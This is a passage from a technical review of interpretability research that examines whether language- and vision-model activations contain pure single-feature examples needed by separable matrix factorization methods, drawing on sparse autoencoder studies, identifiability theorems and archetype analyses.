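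Convex-hull methods also require the weights in each column to sum to one, or at most one. When fifty features are active at full strength, their weights sum to 50. If their directions are nearly orthogonal, the activation vector is about seven times as long as a pure column and lies far outside the hull of the pure columns. One therefore has to normalize the data or work with cones. Cones impose a stricter condition, that no feature be a nonnegative combination of the others at any scale.

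### Signed activations and pointed cones

The extreme rays of a cone determine the cone only if it is pointed, meaning that it does not contain both a nonzero vector x and its opposite −x. As Kumar and colleagues note, nonnegative data form a pointed cone, because the opposite of a nonzero nonnegative vector has a negative entry. Activations with both positive and negative entries may form a cone that is not pointed.

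The feature directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) positively span the plane, which means every vector in the plane is a nonnegative combination of them. The cone they generate is therefore the whole plane, which has no edges and so no extreme rays to find. Purity also becomes ambiguous. Because the three directions sum to zero, (1, 0) can be written as the first direction alone or as twice the first plus the second and third. Only a preference for sparse weights favors the first description.

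Normalization fails as well. The entries of (−1, −1) sum to −2, and dividing by this sum gives (½, ½), which points the opposite way and looks like a mixture of the other two features. XRAY can use any vector p in place of the column sum, provided pᵀx is positive for every data column x. But no such p exists if the cone contains both x and −x, because pᵀx and −pᵀx can't both be positive.

Random feature directions would almost certainly cause this problem. By Wendel's theorem, the probability that some vector p has a positive inner product with all of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions equals the probability of at most 767 heads in 4,095 fair coin flips, which is less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. If no such p exists, the directions positively span the whole space. Learned features are not random, but Nelson and colleagues cite a finding that trained SAE dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite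 directions. A single pair of exactly opposite directions is enough to prevent the cone from being pointed.

Whether the cone is pointed therefore depends on where in the network the activations come from. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the hidden units of a ReLU layer have nonnegative activations and their cone is always pointed. Entries in a transformer's residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to, can have either sign. Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, and the output of a common one, GELU, can fall to about −0.17.

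ReLU activations have a different problem, because features that add up before the ReLU need not add up after it. If one feature contributes (1, −1) before the ReLU and another contributes (−1, 2), their pure columns after the ReLU are (1, 0) and (0, 2). When both are active, the layer produces (0, 1) instead of the sum (1, 2), and the difference counts as noise.

The residual stream could still form a pointed cone in practice. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) notes that transformer representations often concentrate in a narrow cone, with high cosine similarity even between unrelated inputs. The average activation vector might then serve as p. But if the similarity comes from an offset u that is present in every vector, the pure columns have the form u + h·w_i. A position with k features at strength 1 has the activation vector

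u + w₁ + … + w_k = average of u + k·w₁, …, u + k·w_k.

If u and the k directions are linearly independent, this vector lies in the cone of those features' pure columns only if at least one of the features occurs alone at strength k or more.

Centering the data removes a shared offset, but it also makes each column the negative of the sum of the others, so the cone the columns generate is never pointed.

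### Unexplained activation counts as noise

Barbarino and Gillis use N for model misfit as well as measurement noise. A network's activations can be recorded almost exactly, so N consists mainly of misfit, such as non-additive structure and features missing from W.

This misfit can be small relative to an activation vector but large relative to a single feature. Suppose 50 features are active, each contributing a vector of length 1 in a nearly orthogonal direction, and together they explain 90% of the activation vector's squared length. The total squared length is about 50/0.9, or 55.6, so the unexplained part has length √5.56, or about 2.4, more than twice the length of any one feature's contribution. With ten active features, the unexplained part is still about as long as one feature's contribution. Positions with few active features may have less misfit, but the usual noise level ε depends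 on the column with the largest error.

### Recovery from almost pure data

Pure examples matter for finding W, but decoding activations with a known W does not require them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that, in classical results, sufficiently sparse and diverse data are enough to identify the dictionary. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove that, when the dictionary is known, a single ReLU layer can with high probability identify which features are active. Their theorem requires a nearly tight dictionary with little overlap between directions, and allows the expected number of active features to be as large as the order of m/log r. For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, m/log r is about 92, although the theorem gives only the order of magnitude.

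*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers an unknown dictionary of independent features, each inactive with probability S. It states that a sparse autoencoder recovers the true features as S approaches 1, provided that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. In this limit, almost every input with any active feature has exactly one. That is a much stronger condition than separability, which needs only one pure column per feature. With many independent features, 95% of nonzero inputs are pure when the average number of active features per input (L0) is 0.1, but only 58% are when it is 1. With 200 features, even S = 0.99 gives an average of two active features per input.

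Feature shrinking can occur when inputs are less sparse. In their example, the feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation vector is (0.5, 0.2), because the second and third features largely cancel. An SAE with the correct directions outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is actually the strongest, appears weaker than the first. No decoder could recover the true strengths from this vector alone, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation.

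The condition on inner products also limits superposition, because at most 2m nonzero vectors in m dimensions can satisfy it. In their synthetic test, Cui and colleagues used 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the condition allows at most 40. They suggest that SAEs with other activation functions, such as TopK, may also recover features whose directions have positive inner products.

With more features than dimensions, the condition is incompatible with a pointed cone. Some combination of the directions, with coefficients that are not all zero, must equal zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two nonnegative combinations, with no directions in common, that equal the same vector v. The squared length of v is a sum of nonnegative multiples of inner products between different directions. None of these inner products is positive, so v must be zero. Some directions therefore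 cancel with positive weights, so the cone contains both a direction and its opposite, which a pointed cone cannot.

The claim that the SAE's solution is unique needs an additional condition, because the loss in this model measures only reconstruction. For example, the four features (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) satisfy the condition on inner products, but an SAE whose four directions are rotated by 45 degrees from them also reconstructs every activation vector perfectly. It represents each true feature as two active units of strength 0.71. A sparsity penalty on the sum of the strengths would favor the true directions, for which the sum is 1 instead of 1.41.

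### Recovery without pure examples

Chen and colleagues identify features from data in which every column may be a mixture. Transposed to the notation used here, their main conditions are:

- Each column of H has length 1 and at most s nonzero entries, where s stays constant as r grows.
- When a feature is active, its average strength does not approach zero.
- Among the inputs that contain feature i, the fraction that also contain feature j is much smaller than 1/√r, for every other feature j.
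- The feature directions are nearly orthogonal.

Averaging shows why these conditions can replace purity. The average of all activation vectors that contain feature i keeps a substantial weight on w_i, while the weight on the other features is spread thinly over many nearly orthogonal directions. For example, if there are 10,000 features and every input contains exactly three of equal strength, chosen at random, then no input is pure. In the average, however, the other features together contribute a vector only about 2% as long as the contribution of w_i, so the average points within about 1.2 degrees of w_i.

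This calculation assumes we already know which inputs contain the feature. Chen and colleagues instead prove that H is approximately invertible, so some linear transformation of the data recovers the directions. Any other factorization that meets the same conditions must have nearly the same directions, except that it may split one feature into several.

They also prove that a modified training procedure finds the features if the directions are random and the SAE is wide enough. The required width is about a million units per feature when each input has three equally strong features and each unit fires on 1% of inputs. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions and three active features per input, eight units per feature were enough when features rarely occurred together. Recovery dropped sharply as the co-occurrence rate approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

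Nelson and colleagues identify a feature's direction from how it combines with other features. If some inputs contain apple and red, and others contain apple and round, each group lies in a plane. The two planes meet along the direction of apple, even though apple never occurs alone. Their theorem compares two SAEs that each reconstruct almost all inputs with a small error and use at most k directions per input. It requires the directions used by any two inputs, taken together, to be nearly orthogonal. For any two features, it must also be possible for two inputs to share only the first feature, and for two inputs with no features in common to contain the first and second respectively. Feature strengths must vary enough to fill out the planes, or the higher-dimensional subspaces when k is larger than 2.

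Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that the dictionaries and weights of the two SAEs agree up to order and sign, with differences that vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero. The shared directions may still not be the network's true features. Nelson and colleagues regard agreement between runs as a minimum requirement, since two runs that disagree cannot both be right. They also allow negative weights, so one direction can replace an opposite pair and the data need not form a pointed cone.

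In a synthetic test with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, where every input was a mixture, their best SAE reached an average cosine similarity of 0.999 between runs, compared with 0.606 for a standard TopK SAE. On Pythia-160m, however, the same design scored 0.797, slightly below the TopK SAE's 0.813. Their design had the lowest reconstruction error of those tested, so they attribute its lower score to the optimization rather than the encoder's capacity.

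*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) replaces the purity requirement with a condition on how widely the feature strengths spread. It gives an exact criterion for when an autoencoder with nonnegative hidden units and minimal energy use recovers the true features. But the result requires the feature directions to be linearly independent, which excludes superposition.

The table compares these assumptions with separability.

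| Result | Active features per input | Needs pure examples | Allows superposition | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any number | One per feature | Yes, with hull-based methods | Feature directions |
| Cui and colleagues | Almost never more than one | Almost all active inputs | Up to 2m features | Feature directions, given a sparsity penalty |
| Chen and colleagues | At most s | No | Yes | Feature directions, up to splitting |
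| Nelson and colleagues | At most k | No | Yes | Directions that agree between runs |
| Dorrell and colleagues | Any number | No | No | Feature directions |

The problem of apple and fruit remains even when pure examples are not required. If apple always occurs with fruit, their co-occurrence rate is 100%, which violates the condition of Chen and colleagues. Any two inputs that share apple also share fruit, so the condition of Nelson and colleagues fails too. One direction for fruit and another for fruit and apple together then fit the data equally well. Cui and colleagues suggest that SAEs tend to recover features that do not overlap in this way, which could partly explain why a specific feature such as apple often absorbs the general feature it implies.

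## Evidence on whether activations contain single-feature examples

No published study appears to have run SPA, XRAY or a self-dictionary program on a neural network's activations and then checked whether each selected input contains a single feature. The evidence is indirect, and most of it depends on sparse autoencoders.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, came closest by applying column-pivoted QR, which selects the same columns as SPA, to the 16,384 learned directions of an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-9B. Because the columns were these directions instead of activation vectors, the selection gives no information about individual inputs. Levinson used it only as a starting point for clustering the directions into 512 or 768 groups.

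Levinson next kept, for each group, only the part of every activation vector that the group's features contribute, and fitted the results with a neural version of archetypal analysis. The 13 most promising groups formed triangles or tetrahedra. Such a shape can arise even if each feature covers its own region and nothing is mixed, so Levinson tested whether an input's position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

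One of the five seemed to represent grammatical person, with corners for the first, second and third person. But 78% of the inputs near a corner were near the second-person one, and a language model could rarely recognize their text as second-person, so that corner may just be a default state. Even a perfect corner would only show that an input is pure with respect to grammatical person, because Levinson had removed all other features before the fit.

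### Active features and unexplained variance

SAEs for language models usually have dozens of active features per token (their L0). *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for seven Qwen models with an L0 of 50 or 100. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 for most users. If features were independent, an L0 of 50 would make exactly pure examples too rare to find in any realistic data set. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the word "growing" in a one-layer model, an example that was chosen because so few features were active but still had four.

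A few strong features may account for most of an activation vector. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines the last position of sentences that the model must complete with a name. The SAE's L0 was 87.3, but the ten strongest features explained 84% of the variance and the top 20 explained 95%. The strongest feature explained only 25%. If the contributions are nearly orthogonal, the rest of the vector is about 1.7 times as long as that feature's contribution (√(0.75/0.25)), so a typical vector in this test is far from pure.

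SAEs also leave part of the activation unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports how much for Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs released in 2024 for Gemma 2. For comparison, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers an archetypal SAE trained on the vision model DINOv2, and *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers AlphaEarth and Tessera, two models that turn satellite pixels into vectors. The last column of the table estimates the length of the unexplained part relative to one feature's contribution. Like the earlier calculation for 50 active features, this estimate assumes that the contributions are nearly orthogonal and equal in length. If a fraction u of the variance is unexplained, the ratio is √(L0 · u/(1 − u)).

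| Activations | L0 | Variance unexplained | Unexplained length ÷ one feature's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 38 | 21.3% | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 74 | 17.7% | 4.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 64 | 20.7% | 4.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 121 | 17.3% | 5.0 |
| DINOv2 | 8 | under 12% | up to 1.0 |
| AlphaEarth | 16 | 2.7% | 0.7 |
| Tessera | 16 | 8.4% | 1.2 |

Raising L0 reduces the unexplained share, but it also makes each feature a smaller part of the vector, so the ratio gets worse in these examples.

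SPA's guarantee covers far less noise than this. For 2,304 orthonormal features, the most that SPA could extract from Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations, the guarantee allows noise of only 0.013% of a feature's length. The smallest ratio for Gemma-2-2B, 3.2, is about 25,000 times that limit. Even in the earlier test with Gaussian noise, where SPA tolerated far more noise than its guarantee allows, it failed once the longest noise column exceeded about 44% of the length of the longest basis vector.

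These ratios are averages over many tokens. A larger dictionary could capture some of the unexplained part, but its new features would add to the count of active features.

### Features that are active on many tokens

A few very common features can prevent purity even if the average L0 is low. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, study dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether SAE training creates them, they removed their directions from Gemma-2-2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of equally many sparse features did not have this effect, so the dense features reflect something in the activations themselves.

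Many of these features represent properties that every token has, such as its part of speech or its distance from the start of the sentence. Others raise or lower the model's scores for all words that begin with a certain letter. In the layer studied, the features for R, M, T, D, I, U and C were each active on 11% to 16% of tokens. If these seven were independent, only about a third of tokens would activate none of them.

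The densest features tend to form pairs with nearly opposite directions, and each pair represents one quantity that can be positive or negative. If each feature in a pair is active on 45% of tokens and the two are never active together, neither is active on the remaining 10%. With three independent pairs like this, none of the six features would be active on only 0.1% of tokens. Fel and colleagues found even clearer cases in DINOv2, where three features were active throughout the data set and indicated whether an image patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

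One could project out the dense directions before looking for pure columns, since a projection does not change the weights of the other features. A column would then be pure if its input contained only one feature besides dense ones such as position and part of speech. This weaker property might be enough for many purposes, but the projection would also remove any sparse feature that lies in the subspace of dense directions.

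### Selective features in mixed activations

Researchers have found many features that respond to only a few words. This selectivity is a property of a row of H, which lists one feature's weights across all inputs, whereas purity is a property of a column, which lists every feature's weight in one input. The following example shows selectivity without purity.

| Feature | "coffee", early in the sentence | "coffee", late | "tea", late |
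|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tea | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Early position | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Late position | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The coffee feature is active only on "coffee", but every column contains two features.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for features tied to a single word. They required that the word and its variants make up at least 60% of a feature's 20 strongest activations, and that the strongest activation clearly exceed the second. In GPT-2 Small, 364 of 294,912 features qualified, and 91% of those were in the first of the 12 layers. The 364 features equal 1.48% of the number of features in one layer. The corresponding figures for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B were 0.47% and 0.14%.

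Using a second detection method, they removed single-word features from the activations and measured the model's score for the associated word. The score fell in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. This is good evidence that the model uses these features, but it does not show that they occur alone.

Pure activations are most likely in early layers, where little information from other words has been mixed in. In models that do not add position vectors to their inputs, every occurrence of a token starts as the same vector. If each token counts as its own feature, these vectors are all pure. But a factorization that finds them only returns the model's vocabulary and does not identify features that tokens share, such as what "coffee" and "tea" have in common.

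Dependence on a small group of words is more common. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) picked the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary text in each of 14 combinations of model, layer and data set. Between 30% and 78% of them had more than half of their total activation on just 30 tokens. Because the features were chosen for distinguishing reasoning text, the percentages may not hold for SAE features in general. Also, 30 tokens can cover several concepts. When Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the tokens that most activated a feature into ordinary text, 45% to 90% of the features became measurably more active, but the activation vectors of the inserted tokens would still have contained information about the surrounding text.

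*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that the most common tokens have features of their own, while rarer tokens share features with similar tokens. In its experiments, 24% of the features did not activate on any single token.

The label on a selective feature may also be wrong. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined a feature of Llama 3.1 labeled "references to coffee". It also activated on "coffin", because it responded to the letters "coff". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. An input that activated only this feature would be a pure example of a word fragment rather than of coffee.

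Showing the model a word by itself does not isolate a single feature either. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) compares the 32 strongest features for a class name, such as "fish", with the 32 most frequent features for members of that class in context. The two lists shared 15 to 25 features, so the class name alone activated at least 15.

The token that marks the beginning of a text is a better candidate. In language models of this kind, no position receives information from later ones, so the first position's activation vector is the same for every text. This vector often has a very large norm, so SPA would probably select it first. But because the vector never varies, it can't show whether it consists of one feature or 20 features that always occur together. SAE studies provide little evidence about it, because Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope exclude start tokens from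 their training data, and Qwen-Scope filters out activations with large norms.

### Models with known belief states

With artificial data, researchers can know the true corners in advance. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can calculate the probability of each state. For three states, these probabilities are the coordinates of a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Levinson builds on earlier experiments in which the activations of small transformers trained on such sequences formed the same shape.

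However, the data may never reach the corners. Suppose there are two states, the process switches with probability 0.1 at each step, and each state emits its typical token with probability 0.8 and the other state's token with probability 0.2. If the observer gives the first state probability p and then sees its typical token, the new probability is

0.8q / (0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)), where q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

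An observer who starts with a probability of 50% never goes above 96.4%, however often this token appears. If the activations follow these probabilities exactly, SPA returns two mixtures with weights no more extreme than 96.4% and 3.6%. These mixtures fit the data perfectly, so here again a perfect fit does not prove that the examples are pure.

Similar shapes occur in ordinary language models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives these models long sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models and fits a linear map from activations to belief states. The map recovered more information about the belief states than next-token probabilities alone would provide, and the surplus matched the theoretical prediction for each process.

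Such a map can hide any amount of mixing. If A is the map and x is an activation vector, then A(x + z) = Ax for every z with Az = 0, so an activation can map exactly to a corner of the triangle while containing many other features. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used natural-looking text with a built-in hidden variable that had eight states arranged in a ring. Most of the residual stream carried ordinary language features. The ring did not appear in the two main directions of variation among the states' average activations, although a search of other directions could find it.

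### Archetypes in a vision model

Fel and colleagues tested archetypal analysis directly on DINOv2 activations. They fitted archetypes to the patches of one image at a time and compared the reconstruction error with that of their SAE, which had 32,000 directions and eight active features per patch. About ten archetypes per image were enough to match the SAE's error, even though the archetypes had to be averages of the image's own patches.

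This shows that the patches of one image lie close to a shape with few corners, which is unusual for points in 768 dimensions. But the comparison favors the archetypes, because they are chosen separately for each image, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images. Ten archetypes also span at most nine dimensions around the mean, so principal component analysis with nine components would fit at least as well. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the patches are low-dimensional than that the archetypes are pure. Anything that all patches of an image share, such as lighting, is part of every archetype.

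Fel and colleagues propose that each activation is a sum of points, one from each of several convex hulls. One hull might have archetypes for animals, another for colors and a third for positions. The set of all such sums is the Minkowski sum of the hulls.

Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, would naturally produce this structure. A head computes a vector v_i for each position i and outputs the weighted average α₁v₁ + … + α_n v_n. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the output lies in the convex hull of the vectors v_i. The layer applies a linear map to each head's output, which turns one hull into another, and adds up the results. But the vectors v_i depend on the image, and the layer adds its output to an existing activation, so this argument does not establish one fixed set of hulls for the whole network.

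If the hypothesis is correct, methods that search for corners find combinations instead of features. For two hulls P and Q and any direction u, the largest value of uᵀ(p + q) over p in P and q in Q is the largest uᵀp plus the largest uᵀq, so each corner of the sum is a corner of P plus a corner of Q. With the animals rabbit, fox and cat and the colors brown and white, the sum can have six corners, such as "brown rabbit" and "white fox", and none of them is a rabbit without a color. Ten hulls with three archetypes each can produce 59,049 corners from only 30 archetypes. Donoho and Stodden's stick figures have the same structure, but activations need not have an equivalent of the marker pixels that separate the limbs.

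The activations of one layer are also not enough to identify the hulls, because Fel and colleagues show that different collections of hulls can have the same sum. In the simplest case, adding a vector to every archetype in one hull and subtracting it from every archetype in another leaves the sum unchanged. A more serious ambiguity occurs with the hexagon whose corners are the six orderings of (2, 1, 0). It is the sum of two triangles, one with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the other with corners (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). It is also the sum of the three line segments that connect pairs of unit vectors. An analyst could find either two properties with three values each or three properties with two values each, and all the archetypes are nonnegative in both cases.

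Fel and colleagues call their evidence for the hypothesis preliminary. Apart from the archetype test, they found that the archetypes tend to be active in groups. They also found that straight lines between two patches' activations quickly leave the region where the data lie, while paths through neighboring data points stay close to it. This second finding does not clearly favor a sum of hulls, because such a sum is convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. Under the hypothesis, the lines could leave the data only if the data left parts of the sum empty or if different patches used different hulls, which the hypothesis allows.

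One proposal is to use attention weights and earlier layers to separate the hulls. A single head's output is nearly pure when almost all the attention weight is on one position, which can be read directly from the weights. But the vector from that position could still contain many features.

### Testing purity without a learned dictionary

Most of these results are limited because the number of active features in an input depends on the dictionary used to count them, which comes from an SAE whose sparsity someone chose. For the same model's activations, Qwen-Scope has one SAE that uses 50 features per token and another that uses 100. In one training configuration in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the number of active features (L0) ranged from about 1,440 to 1,990 depending on the amount and selection of training data, although every version preserved at least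 98.8% of the language model's performance.

A TopK SAE with k = 1 would make every input look pure. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the data contain only (1, 0) and (1, 1). With k = 1 and two directions, the SAE can fit the data perfectly by learning the mixture (1, 1) as a feature alongside (1, 0), without ever learning (0, 1). A low L0 is therefore not evidence of purity. An L0 that is too high can make pure inputs look mixed, because the SAE can use the extra features to fit noise or to split one true feature into several, so a high L0 is not conclusive evidence against purity.

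The number of selective features also depends on the SAE. Cho and colleagues initially found 46 times fewer single-word features in an SAE for Llama than in one for a Gemma model of similar size. They attribute the near absence of these features in the Llama SAE to a change of activation function after training, which altered the activation values.

Synthetic data avoid this problem because the true weights are known. Levinson trained a small transformer on five independent hidden Markov models at once. Every token depended on all five, so no input was pure. The method identified all five components and explained an average of 61% of the variance in their belief states. A useful variation would add inputs with only one component and measure how many SPA or XRAY needs, and how pure they must be, to recover the corners. The same could be done in a real model by adding artificial features with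 known directions to recorded activations.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tests interpretability methods on known concepts in two language models. One method is trained on differences between pairs of activations. If two inputs have feature weights h and h′, their activations differ by W(h − h′) plus noise, so features with equal weights cancel. The difference can therefore contain a single feature even when both inputs are mixtures. But if one property replaces another, as when a singular noun becomes plural, the difference contains both features with opposite signs, so it is not a pure column as defined in separable NMF.

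Pairs like these also show that changing one property of the text can change more than one unit of the network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used sentence pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". In Llama 3.1, reproducing the model's choice between the two verbs almost perfectly took about 200 neurons. This result does not rule out a single feature for grammatical number, because the neurons are spread over many layers and a single direction within one layer can involve many neurons.

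Controlled pairs could also test the inputs that a separable method selects. Suppose SPA selects the word "coffee" at the start of a sentence. A researcher could move the word to a later position, keep everything else as similar as possible, and compare the two activation vectors. If both contained only the coffee feature, they would point in the same direction apart from noise, so an angle larger than noise can explain would mean that at least one of them is mixed. Repeating this for tense, topic and language would show which other features the selected input might contain. Passing all these tests would still not prove purity, because a feature present in every version would go unnoticed.
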